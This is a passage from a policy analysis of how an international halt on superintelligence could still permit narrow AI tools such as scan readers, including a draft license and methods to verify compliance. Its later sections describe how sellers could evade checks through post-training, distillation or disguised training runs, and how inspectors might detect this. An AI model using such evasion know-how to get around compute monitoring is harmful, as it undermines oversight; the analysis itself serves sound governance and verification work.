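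The cloud permission appears only in the draft treaty's accompanying notes, not in its articles. The notes also include a stricter option, under which members could ban outsiders from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet. A ban on using models over the internet would cut off every such model, including the clinic's scan reader.

### Buying AI from non-members

No article in the draft stops a hospital in a member state from buying AI software made outside the coalition. But Article VIII forbids members to fund or otherwise assist banned research. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, MIRI explains that this rule would apply to people and firms as well as governments, and to research anywhere in the world.

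A hospital would probably be safe buying from a company that only makes AI tools for reading scans. If the vendor also ran a frontier laboratory, the hospital's payment might count as funding banned research. The draft doesn't settle whether paying for an unrelated product counts, and a cautious bank would probably assume it does.

The post also goes further than the draft by proposing import bans on AI services from non-member countries. MIRI argues that outside firms could otherwise undercut the coalition's by avoiding the costs of safety and monitoring. That argument works for a large general model but hardly applies to a scan reader trained with 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because a member's firm could train the same model without approval. Banning only services whose models took more than 10²² FLOP to train would deal with most of the unfair competition and still let the hospital buy the scan reader.

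But MIRI also wants the ban to penalize countries that stay outside the coalition. Countries that join would be rewarded with access to the coalition's computing clusters and beneficial AI technology. An exemption for narrow AI would weaken both the penalty and the reward, since countries outside the coalition could sell their harmless products and buy the coalition's products.

How well this leverage works depends on the country. A government prepared to defy both the United States and China over superintelligence probably won't give in to protect its exports of diagnostic software. A small country hesitating over the cost of joining might be easier to persuade, but it is also unlikely to be training frontier models. The import ban would therefore put the most pressure on the countries that pose the least danger, and it would harm hospitals on both sides.

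### Sanctions under Article XII

Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. A member may then take "Protective Actions", such as cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or a military strike on a data center. These are a last resort. Except in emergencies, members should first try other measures, including:

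- trade restrictions or economic sanctions;
- asset restrictions;
- visa bans;
- an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The council can also call for sanctions against a member that breaks the agreement. None of the 15 articles exempts narrow AI from these sanctions. Article IV(4) covers training by members, and the permission in Article VIII covers research. Neither addresses whether a bank may process a payment to a vendor in a sanctioned state.

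Article XII is more specific about force. A member that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The member must stop when the threat is gone, and the council reviews whether the action was proportionate. Members must also minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical". This last duty could also be read to cover sanctions, but it is "subject to mission requirements", which suggests that it was written for military operations. A hospital near a bombed data center therefore has a clearer, if modest, claim to protection than one that loses its diagnostic software to a trade ban.

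The draft may omit such details because annexes are expected to fill many of its gaps. It also leaves the design of sanctions to individual members. If France exempted medical AI and the United States did not, a French bank with American business would probably follow the stricter American rule. A halt agreement could reduce such differences by including from the start a common exemption like the one Resolution 2664 created for humanitarian aid.

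### *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*

Other proposals try to describe permitted AI by its properties. *A Narrow Path*, a plan the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years through national laws followed by international institutions. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose capabilities nobody can bound in advance. It would also keep general intelligence below a superhuman level and require licenses for large models.

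Anything outside these categories could continue. A program that only marks tumors on X-rays would clearly qualify, since it can't write code or act outside the hospital's system. A coding assistant would be a harder case, because programmers might use it to improve an AI model. These conditions match the danger more closely than a computation threshold does, but a bank would depend on an expert body to check them.

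ControlAI's founder had already proposed a worldwide limit on the computation used for advanced AI, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023; draft revised September 2025). Such a limit needs no definition of narrow AI, because it doesn't apply to smaller models, whatever their purpose.

The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025) gives the best-known definition of which AI should stay legal. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and says developers must not build it until they can guarantee that it is secure. He wants people to build tool AI instead. In TWiT's interview *Beyond Tool AI*, he describes today's systems as mostly tools that "sit there until you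 ask them to do something".

Because Aguirre objects to the combination, his test allows more systems than an exemption for narrow AI alone or for tools alone would. The wheat-trading program is autonomous and may be very good at its job, but it passes because it is narrow. The general chat assistant passes because it acts only when a user asks it something. Systems that pass can still be regulated. Aguirre says governments must prohibit some developments, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and must manage general and powerful systems.

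The weakness is that each property is a matter of degree, and a customer can easily add autonomy after the sale. Aguirre accepts that definitions of prohibited development should be as precise as possible and easy to verify, and he relies partly on tracking computing power to make them so.

Aguirre would count computation differently from MIRI. He would trace an AI system's output back through every computation that could have changed it, including training and data preparation. If another AI model produced some of the training data, the computation behind that model would count too. The tracing would stop only where a person had made a significant change to the input.

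Suppose a company uses 10²¹ FLOP to fine-tune a frontier model to read hospital scans. Under MIRI's draft, this is a small run that needs no approval. But all of the frontier model's computation counts toward the fine-tuned model's total under Aguirre's method. It could also count toward the total for a small model trained from scratch on scans that a frontier model had labeled, unless doctors had substantially corrected the labels.

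Aguirre's method works better for purchases from a sanctioned country, because it identifies products that depend on frontier training. But it would be much harder to carry out. A vendor may not know how its supplier trained a model or where all the data came from, and tracing all of this would cost more than most hospital subscriptions. A workable rule might count only the base model and any model used to generate training data.

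### Objections to the treaties

MIRI argues that a halt could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly every step of making advanced chips. Countries outside the coalition could not replace their chips as these wore out or became obsolete, so their computing capacity would gradually shrink. The argument is strong if the United States and China both join, but much weaker if China stays out and keeps making its own chips.

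*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a computation threshold above which developers would face additional requirements rather than a ban. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop development well before that point. They admit their approach forgoes some beneficial AI. A threshold that triggers checks would block fewer useful products, but it depends on the checks catching a dangerous model in time.

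Critics of *A Narrow Path* argue that its conditions would be costly and unpopular, and that it relies on regulators independent of politics, which is unrealistic in China. A regulator under political pressure might also classify a favored company's general model as narrow. MIRI's draft guards against this by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors, but their mutual suspicion could delay genuine medical projects too.

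Another worry is that a treaty to track chips and monitor researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think unrestricted development is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivaled power. They suggest shared international control and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. Their reply will persuade only those who already think superintelligence is likely soon, because anyone else will see a certain loss of privacy as the greater harm than a speculative danger.

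Some people who take the danger seriously think the draft permits too much. As long as large numbers of AI chips exist, a government that quit the agreement could switch them to frontier training before anyone could stop it. The proposal estimates that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. It keeps the chips anyway so that people can go on using existing AI, on the expectation that inspectors would notice a violation in time. The permissions for hospitals and other ordinary users therefore create a security risk even when nobody abuses them, because a government could seize the servers that run their tools and use them for a frontier project.

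## What the cases have in common, and a draft license for permitted AI

Governments have tied permissions to many things, including the name of an aid group and the speed of a chip. In the table, "who checks" means whoever must decide whether the permission covers a particular deal.

| Case | What the permission turns on | Who checks | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN aid exemption | Listed actor, humanitarian purpose | Aid groups and their banks | Banks still refused some permitted payments |
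| US licenses for food, medicine and aid | Purpose, item and recipient | Banks | Banks refused permitted payments |
| Iranian food purchases through Halkbank | Purpose, as shown in documents | The bank | Fictitious purchases released oil money |
| Swiss payment channel to Iran | Reviewed contract | Swiss and US governments | Six deals in six years |
| US license for internet software in Iran | Listed function | Sellers | Sellers held back while the license required "personal" use |
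| Iraq, before the review list | Reviewed contract | Members of the sanctions committee | $5.3 billion of contracts on hold |
| Iraq, with the review list | Reviewed item | UN experts | Kickbacks on approved goods |
| Iran procurement channel | Reviewed item and end use | Exporting state and a working group | Few proposals, and some trade bypassed the channel |
| US rule on investment in Chinese AI | Training compute and field of use | Investors | The ban's threshold missed some capable models |
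| US chip rules | Quantity, buyer and location | Exporters and the Commerce Department | Smuggling, and rental from abroad |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training compute, with carve-outs by field | American and Chinese inspectors | Untested |

The kind of error seems to depend on who checks each deal. Banks and sellers that had to judge deals themselves, and faced penalties for mistakes, often turned down business that the rules allowed. When governments reviewed each deal, the usual problem was delay or low use. This pattern is only suggestive, because four of the eleven rows concern Iran, and many banks would have avoided Iranian business under any procedure.

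The proven cases of abuse also all exploited a lack of reliable checks, not a badly written definition. Zarrab and his partners invented food purchases, suppliers to Iraq overcharged for real trucks, and smugglers lied about where their chips were going. Officials had defined food, trucks and chips well enough, but they could not reliably check delivery, price or location. Even a perfect definition of narrow AI would not supply those checks.

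The cases differ on numerical thresholds. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds from its investment rule, four weeks before the Commerce Department's new threshold for rented chips took effect. A data center operator knows how many chips it rents out, but the amount of computation that went into a model may be known only to its developer. This favors limits on chips, though even a rough estimate of compute would distinguish a small model that reads scans from a frontier model.

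### The text of the license

The license below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes that members of a halt regime have frozen the assets of frontier laboratories and banned AI trade with the states that host them. It also assumes that a technical body examines each tool and its seller before the first sale and lists those that qualify in a public register. The body has 20 working days to do this, as the working group for the Iran procurement channel did. Buyers and banks don't have to apply for anything.

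1. Permitted functions: Anyone in a member state may buy a registered AI tool from a sanctioned state, or supply one to users there, for medical diagnosis, translation, speech transcription, weather forecasting or a similar single task. This includes the computing capacity that runs the tool, but not chips or capacity for training.
2. Compute ceiling: Training the tool took no more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The total includes the training of any model that the tool builds on, imitates or takes training data from.
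3. Generality: The tool cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the tool generates language, or makes images or video from text, the seller has to show that it is narrow.
4. Excluded fields: The tool does not design biological sequences or develop other AI systems, and it is not for military, mass-surveillance or hacking use.
5. Excluded sellers: No listed person controls the seller, and listed persons together own less than 50 percent of it. No company in the seller's group trains models above the compute ceiling.
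6. Payment: The buyer pays no more than the price in the register, into the account named there. A bank that has confirmed both may process the payment, and is not liable if the register is wrong.
7. Records: The seller and the buyer each keep counts of use, such as scans read or pages translated, for five years.
8. Expiry: The license has no end date, but its numbers lapse after 12 months unless the technical body renews them. If they lapse, registered tools stay registered and new tools need a specific license. If the body removes a tool from the register, existing customers may use it for another 12 months, except in an emergency.
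9. Specific licenses: Anyone whose transaction fails a condition may apply for a specific license. If the agency does not decide within 30 working days, the members vote on the application.

### Functions, compute and excluded fields

The functions clause follows the US license for internet software in Iran, which also gives examples and leaves room for similar products. A seller's description alone can't show that a tool qualifies. Draft EU guidance from May 2026 addresses a related problem with AI systems that could have high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not rule out high-risk uses, the guidance treats those uses as part of the system's purpose. A halt regime could similarly disqualify a tool advertised for "any task", without approving a tool just because its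 brochure mentions only X-rays.

The compute ceiling is set at the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training in member states. If it were higher, foreign firms could sell products in member states that domestic firms may not make. If it were lower, a hospital could use a domestic weather or imaging model but not an equivalent import. The treaty also requires approval for domestic training above 10²² FLOP, and the examination before registration subjects foreign sellers to a comparable check.

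Deciding which computation to count matters as much as setting the threshold. Developers often train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer leave out the computation used to train the large model. That may be reasonable for EU purposes, but under sanctions it would let a frontier laboratory sell small copies of its best model. The draft license therefore counts the large model's training too, using a simplified version of the tracing that Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human*.

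The Commission also accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30 percent. A seller that reports 8 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁴, just over the draft's ceiling. The technical body could require the top of the error range to stay below the ceiling, a rule that the maker of a small scan reader would have little trouble meeting.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of rule in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that regulators like compute and model size because both are easy to measure, but that both are often poor proxies for harm. They argue that rules should target uses and impacts instead. Their examples include unfair hiring decisions and insecure code, which can come from a model of any size. A halt regime is mainly concerned with how capable AI systems become, and compute tracks capability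 better than it tracks unfair hiring. But the objection applies to biology, where small models can also be dangerous.

For that reason, the draft excludes some fields regardless of model size. The closest precedent is the US investment rule, which is stricter about biological, military and surveillance systems. The exclusion of tools that develop other AI systems comes from *A Narrow Path*.

### The Commission's test for generality

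The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models" to document how they trained them, among other duties. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A company could argue about those words for a long time. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission concluded that it could not write a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general, and offered an indicator with two parts:

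- the model's training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP;
- the model can generate language (as text or audio), or can generate images or video from text.

The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The Commission checked it against eight models of about that size, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. One was an image generator trained for 200,000 processor-hours, which comes to about 10²³ FLOP if the processors ran at half their peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second.

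The Commission chose the second part because a model that generates language can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers image and video generators narrower, but still flexible enough to include.

A model can meet both parts of the indicator and still fall outside the definition. The guidelines give examples of narrow models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the indicator's threshold. A model that transcribes speech meets the indicator because it generates text, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same goes for a model that only composes songs with lyrics. Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather don't meet the second part. Conversely, a smaller model counts as general-purpose if it is good at a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the indicator is "not an absolute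 rule", and the guidelines are not legally binding.

When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models trained with this much compute and another 126 that might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Mayer Brown reported that the compute figure was still the current indicator in July 2026.

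A mistake under a halt regime could let a frontier laboratory sell a general model to thousands of customers, while a mistake under the AI Act may only leave a company without the right paperwork. The draft license therefore keeps the Commission's indicator but requires the seller of a language or image model above 10²³ FLOP to show that the model is narrow. Models below that threshold still need an examination, since one of the Commission's eight was a language model that fell below it.

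Testing whether a narrow tool does its job is fairly easy. As Wang and colleagues explain, an evaluator can hold back some cases with known outcomes and compare the tool's answers with them. But a good score on tumors does not show that a tool can do nothing else. Many scan readers are limited by their design. They accept an image and return an outline and a probability, so nobody can ask them to write code. A model that reads and writes text is harder to check, because examiners could try a few hundred unrelated tasks and still miss one that it does well.

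### Sellers, payments and records

The ownership limit is OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, which banks already apply. The draft adds a test of control, which OFAC has sometimes applied in practice. It also excludes a whole corporate group if any company in it trains models above the ceiling, even if that company is not yet listed. A listed laboratory could still hold 49 percent of a seller and collect nearly half its dividends. A 25 percent limit would reduce that share but exclude more independent companies that once took a laboratory's investment.

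The payment clause gives banks an assurance like the one the US Treasury gave Swiss banks, but it covers a product instead of a single contract. A clerk would check the account number and price against the register, which should take minutes. The price limit is meant to prevent kickbacks like those in Iraq. OFAC says the payment rules for its internet software license are generally the same as for its other Iran licenses. A halt regime could likewise use one set of payment rules for all its permissions, so that banks would not have to learn a new procedure for AI.

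The record-keeping clause is a response to the fictitious food transactions in the Halkbank case. Scan counts are harder to fake than an invoice if the hospital and the seller each keep a count and an inspector can compare both with the number of patients. The clause requires counts rather than images, so nobody has to send patients' scans to an inspector.

### Expiry and specific licenses

An end date can discourage authorities from adapting to a permission, as seems to have happened with the UN's two-year trial of an exemption from its ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions. But fixed numbers go out of date. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are among the most capable, and requires the Commission to adjust that figure when technology changes. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments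 had urged the Commission to update the outdated 2023 threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

The draft handles this by letting the numbers expire while the permission continues. Miotti's similar proposal for a compute-cap treaty includes a conference at least once a year to discuss changes to its thresholds. If the technical body deadlocks, the draft blocks new products and lets hospitals keep the ones they have. This will annoy developers, but a product waiting for approval can do less damage than a dangerous one already on sale. Users could keep using a tool for 12 months after it leaves the register, which would prevent a sudden cutoff like the one that ended the Iran procurement channel.

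OFAC has combined general and specific licenses this way before. When it first authorized free internet communication software for Iran in 2010, it also offered case-by-case licenses for other software and services that help people share information online (Federal Register, 2010). Under the draft, late decisions go to a vote so that an official can't block an application by leaving it unanswered, as members of the Iraq committee could. The vote would have to be by majority, because requiring consensus would bring back the veto.

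### Five transactions

Tumor-detection software is the easiest case. The independent imaging firm in the earlier examples trained its model with roughly 0.05 percent of the computation the ceiling allows, and the program only marks suspicious areas on a scan. Once the technical body registers the program, the hospital can subscribe and its bank can pay. If the firm later replaced the model with a fine-tuned frontier model, the tool would exceed the ceiling and lose its registration.

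A drug company in a member state wants to use a foreign protein model that took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The model would probably pass the generality test because it generates only protein sequences. But it exceeds the compute ceiling and designs biological sequences, so the general license does not cover it. Whether it deserves a specific license is much less clear. The agency would have to weigh possible new drugs against possible pathogens, and it could require the seller to host the model and screen each request. A borderline case would be a model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP that only predicts the shapes of existing proteins. It would be under the ceiling and might not count as designing anything. However, a chemist could use its predictions to choose among new designs, so the technical body would need a more precise definition of design than the draft provides.

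A translation service built on a general model may be the hardest of the five cases. Translation is on the list of permitted functions, and a refugee camp may need it urgently. But if the base model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the service fails the compute test. The Commission's rules on modified models would not change that, because they determine who is responsible for a model rather than whether it is narrow. Under those rules, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and fine-tuning for translation would use far less.

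If the service builds on a model that took only 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, it passes the compute test and the seller does not have to prove that it is narrow. But Wang and colleagues maintain that a general model fine-tuned for one task is still a general model. The seller could add a filter that returns only translations, though a clever user might get around it. Examiners could reasonably disagree about whether to test the model or the filtered service. The word "tool" in the draft supports testing the service. That reading is safer when the model stays on the seller's servers than when customers can download it and remove the filter. A model trained from scratch on pairs of translated sentences would avoid the problem, though it might translate less well.

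The driving-system firm is based in a sanctioned state and wants to rent 3,000 H100s from a data center in a member state to train its software. The general license does not cover this because it excludes capacity for training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten days. Together they also have about four times the computing power at which the US rule on remote access requires a license.

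The firm could apply for a specific license and would have a decent case. Scher and colleagues would allow carve-outs for fields including self-driving vehicles, and inspectors could monitor chips in a member state more easily than in the firm's own country. The agency would need to know whether the firm is training a driving model from scratch or adapting a general model that also handles language. Even with permission to rent the chips, the firm might need another specific license to sell the finished software to a carmaker in a member state, because the software could exceed the compute ceiling.

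The last tool reads scans as safely as the first, but a sanctioned laboratory wholly owns the company that sells it, so the sale fails the ownership test and the hospital has to find another supplier. If the laboratory owned 30 percent of the company, supplied its servers and chose half its board, the technical body would have to decide whether that amounts to control, and lawyers could argue either side.

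If no other company makes a comparable tool, the hospital could apply for a specific license with a condition taken from the oil-for-food program. The hospital would pay into an account that the sanctions regime controls, and the subsidiary could spend the money only on wages, servers and other costs of running the tool. The laboratory would receive no profit while it kept training frontier models. The laboratory might refuse to sell on those terms, but Iraq accepted a similar arrangement because it needed what the money could buy.

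## How hard the license would be to police

Several conditions in the draft license depend on facts that outsiders can't easily check, such as how much computation went into a tool and where its training data came from. The technical body examines these facts before it registers the tool, but the seller could change the tool afterward. Many sellers would also be in states that refused to join the halt, where inspectors have no right to enter data centers.

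### Post-training after registration

A company can change what a model does with a small fraction of the computation used to train it. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3. The company reported in 2025 that this took about 147,000 processor-hours, or roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train V3. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per processor, the post-training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

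Some useful changes take far less compute. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a general model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and raised the model's score on competition mathematics problems from 27 to 50 percent. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow that much post-training without approval.

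Both projects started with models that could already handle text on almost any subject. A model trained only on chest scans has no such abilities to build on. The risk is greater for a narrow product built on a general model, such as the filtered translation service, because a little post-training may restore abilities that the seller suppressed.

The compute ceiling would not reveal such a change. If the service's base model took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, another 10¹⁹ would raise the total by about 0.01 percent. The register could include a cryptographic hash of the approved model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital that runs the tool on its own computers could check its copy against the hash in seconds. It could not do this for a tool on the seller's servers, because it never receives the file. Each legitimate update would need a new entry, so the technical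 body would have to process small updates quickly, perhaps by repeating only its tests for generality.

### A general model sold as a narrow one

A hospital can't tell from a scan reader's output whether the seller is running a small model or a frontier model. The hospital's bank sees only a price and an account number that match the register. An examiner can test the tool and ask for the model, code and training data, but has to rely on the seller to hand over the right ones.

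Distillation makes a model's origins particularly hard to trace. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models in order to improve their own models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributes these claims to Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories. If the claims are accurate, the laboratories sent questions to Claude as a paying customer would and did not need to steal a model file. The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges.

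Training on that material would not take much computation either. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, the formula for training compute gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

The draft license counts the larger model's training toward the ceiling, but this works only if someone finds out that the seller used that model. Anthropic detected distillation on its own service, but a frontier laboratory in a sanctioned state would have little reason to tell the halt regime that a customer was distilling its model for export.

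Anthropic also describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method, so using it doesn't by itself show bad faith. The technical body could put the burden of proof on the seller. If a language tool performed much better than its declared training would explain, and the seller couldn't document its data, the body would treat the tool as over the ceiling. The maker of a scan reader could meet that burden with records of which hospitals supplied the scans and which doctors marked them. A company that had collected its text from the internet would find this harder, because much of the writing there now comes from AI models.

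### Narrow models that are dangerous in themselves

Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a US research organization, and its partners. It can't write an email or read a scan, but its largest version is over the license's ceiling. That version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A version with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2.4 trillion units, which implies about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling.

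Models of that smaller size can already design working viruses. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

The experiment shows that a model can be narrow and well below the compute ceiling, yet still able to do something that governments would want to control. It doesn't show that such a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The viruses in the experiment do not infect people, and their genomes were very short. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and specialists did the work in a well-equipped laboratory.

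The license excludes tools that design biological sequences, so it would exclude such a model. Except in borderline cases, this exclusion is fairly easy to check, because a model trained on DNA or proteins is clearly a biology model. Leaving dangerous data out of training is less protective when a model can be downloaded, because a user could post-train it on the missing data.

### Revenue from permitted sales

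A developer can spend the money it earns from scan readers on anything, including large training runs. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each pay $5,000 a year for a tool, or $50 million in total. A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 25 million H100-hours at the usual assumed speed. At $2 an hour, that would also cost about $50 million.

The license would keep most of this money away from a listed laboratory. If the laboratory owned 49 percent of the seller, and the seller paid its entire 20 percent profit to its owners, the laboratory would receive $4.9 million, a tenth of the cost of the training run.

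Income from exempt tools such as scan readers would cover only a small share of what a leading laboratory spends. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development. That total exceeded OpenAI's revenue for the year, so investors paid for much of it. Blocking investment in frontier laboratories would therefore probably slow them more than blocking sales of scan readers by companies they partly own.

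A seller with no listed shareholders would pass the ownership test but could still send money to a listed laboratory by overpaying it for servers, software or advice. The license could require sellers to report all payments to listed persons, and it could cap those payments at a small share of revenue. It could not stop a government from taxing permitted exports to subsidize its laboratories, but a government determined to build frontier AI would have larger sources of money than a tax on diagnostic software.

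### Better algorithms under a fixed ceiling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations after t years is worth as much as a larger run today:

effective compute = C × gᵗ

The table applies this to the license's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column shows how low the ceiling would have to be in three years to allow no more capability than 10²⁴ FLOP allows now.

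| Yearly improvement | Effective ceiling after one year | Effective ceiling after three years | Ceiling needed in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

The EU presumes a model is among the most capable once its training computation passes a set amount. At the slower rate, a model trained at the fixed ceiling three years from now would match one that today takes more than twice that amount. At the faster rate, it would match one that today takes more than 20 times that amount.

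Estimates of the actual rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. That study measured how well language models predict text and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. Its 95 percent confidence interval was roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. An earlier OpenAI study of image recognition implied a factor of about 1.7, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the factor had reached about 4. A factor of 6 is therefore a fast case, though the 2024 study did not cover gains from post-training.

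Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a ceiling meant for modest tools would weaken less than the table suggests.

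The license's numbers lapse every 12 months, so the technical body could lower the ceiling each year. A ceiling that fell by a factor of 3 each year would take about seven years to reach the 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP used to train the scan reader, and one that fell by a factor of 6 would take a little over four. But a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would need a specific license after the first cut, even if it could only transcribe speech. The body could avoid some of these cases by lowering the ceiling only for models that can generate language and can't be shown to be narrow.

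### Where inspectors would have access

Most methods for checking how a company uses its chips require physical access to the chips. The license could therefore require permitted tools to run in a member state, on the buyer's own computers or in a monitored data center. Sellers would then have to deliver a copy of the model, and some would refuse for fear that someone would copy it.

Policing monitored sites is probably easier than finding hidden ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what would happen if a dangerous model took less and less computing power to train. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while inspectors keep control of known sites because inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. Satellites reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap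 and Barten assessed only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept such intrusive inspections.

### Re-running samples of a tool's work

At a monitored site, inspectors can check whether the registered model is producing the answers by running a random sample of the tool's inputs through their own copy of the model and comparing the results. This is harder with language models because tiny rounding differences can change the text. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs even with the model's random choices switched off.

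In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reduced the problem by having the provider and the inspector use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. More than 98 percent of the tokens then matched. With 300 tokens of output, their test ranked a model compressed to 4-bit numbers as more suspicious than the genuine one over 99.9 percent of the time. A substituted frontier model should differ more than the compressed one did. The researchers have released software for the test, so it is close to usable, although small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the inspector used different chips.

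Mathematical proofs of correct computation would give stronger assurance, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Re-running samples can show that the registered model produced the sampled answers, but not that the model is narrow or that the same chips did no other work between requests.

### Telling training from inference

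A data center that runs permitted tools could also train a prohibited model, but training a model and running one leave different physical traces. To train a model, a chip runs data forward through it, works backward to calculate how the parameters should change, and then updates them. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward step.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables and found that the update was the easiest part of training to recognize. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use.

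Chips in a large data center compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing its declared work and then flagged anything that looked different.

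| Study | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise tested | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in sorting training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy | Nine types of Nvidia chip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | 87% of training runs caught within a day | Simulated data |
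| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of five-second samples flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught | One H200 running a small model |

These are good results for methods that researchers have only begun to test against deliberate disguise. Disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. The disguises that worked best against the simulated building meter made small-scale training take 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

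But none of the studies tested a working data center with thousands of chips and many customers. Kimpson did not test the type of disguise that gave the most trouble in the two other studies of real chips. Rahman and Tajdari's method works only if the operator can't falsify the chip's readings, and preventing that would require tamper-proof hardware. Other work with a rhythm similar to training can also look like training on the building meter.

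Kimpson's method suits the license best, because a registered tool is declared work. A data center that hosts a scan reader could let inspectors record the chips while the tool runs and then leave a probe in place. In his test, the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The recordings have to include every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left one kind out, the monitor flagged all of it. The recordings also have to be free of training, because if the operator trained a model while they were being made, the monitor could later miss hidden training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with their own training runs.

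Power readings are a weaker guide to how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the energy a chip uses as:

E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀

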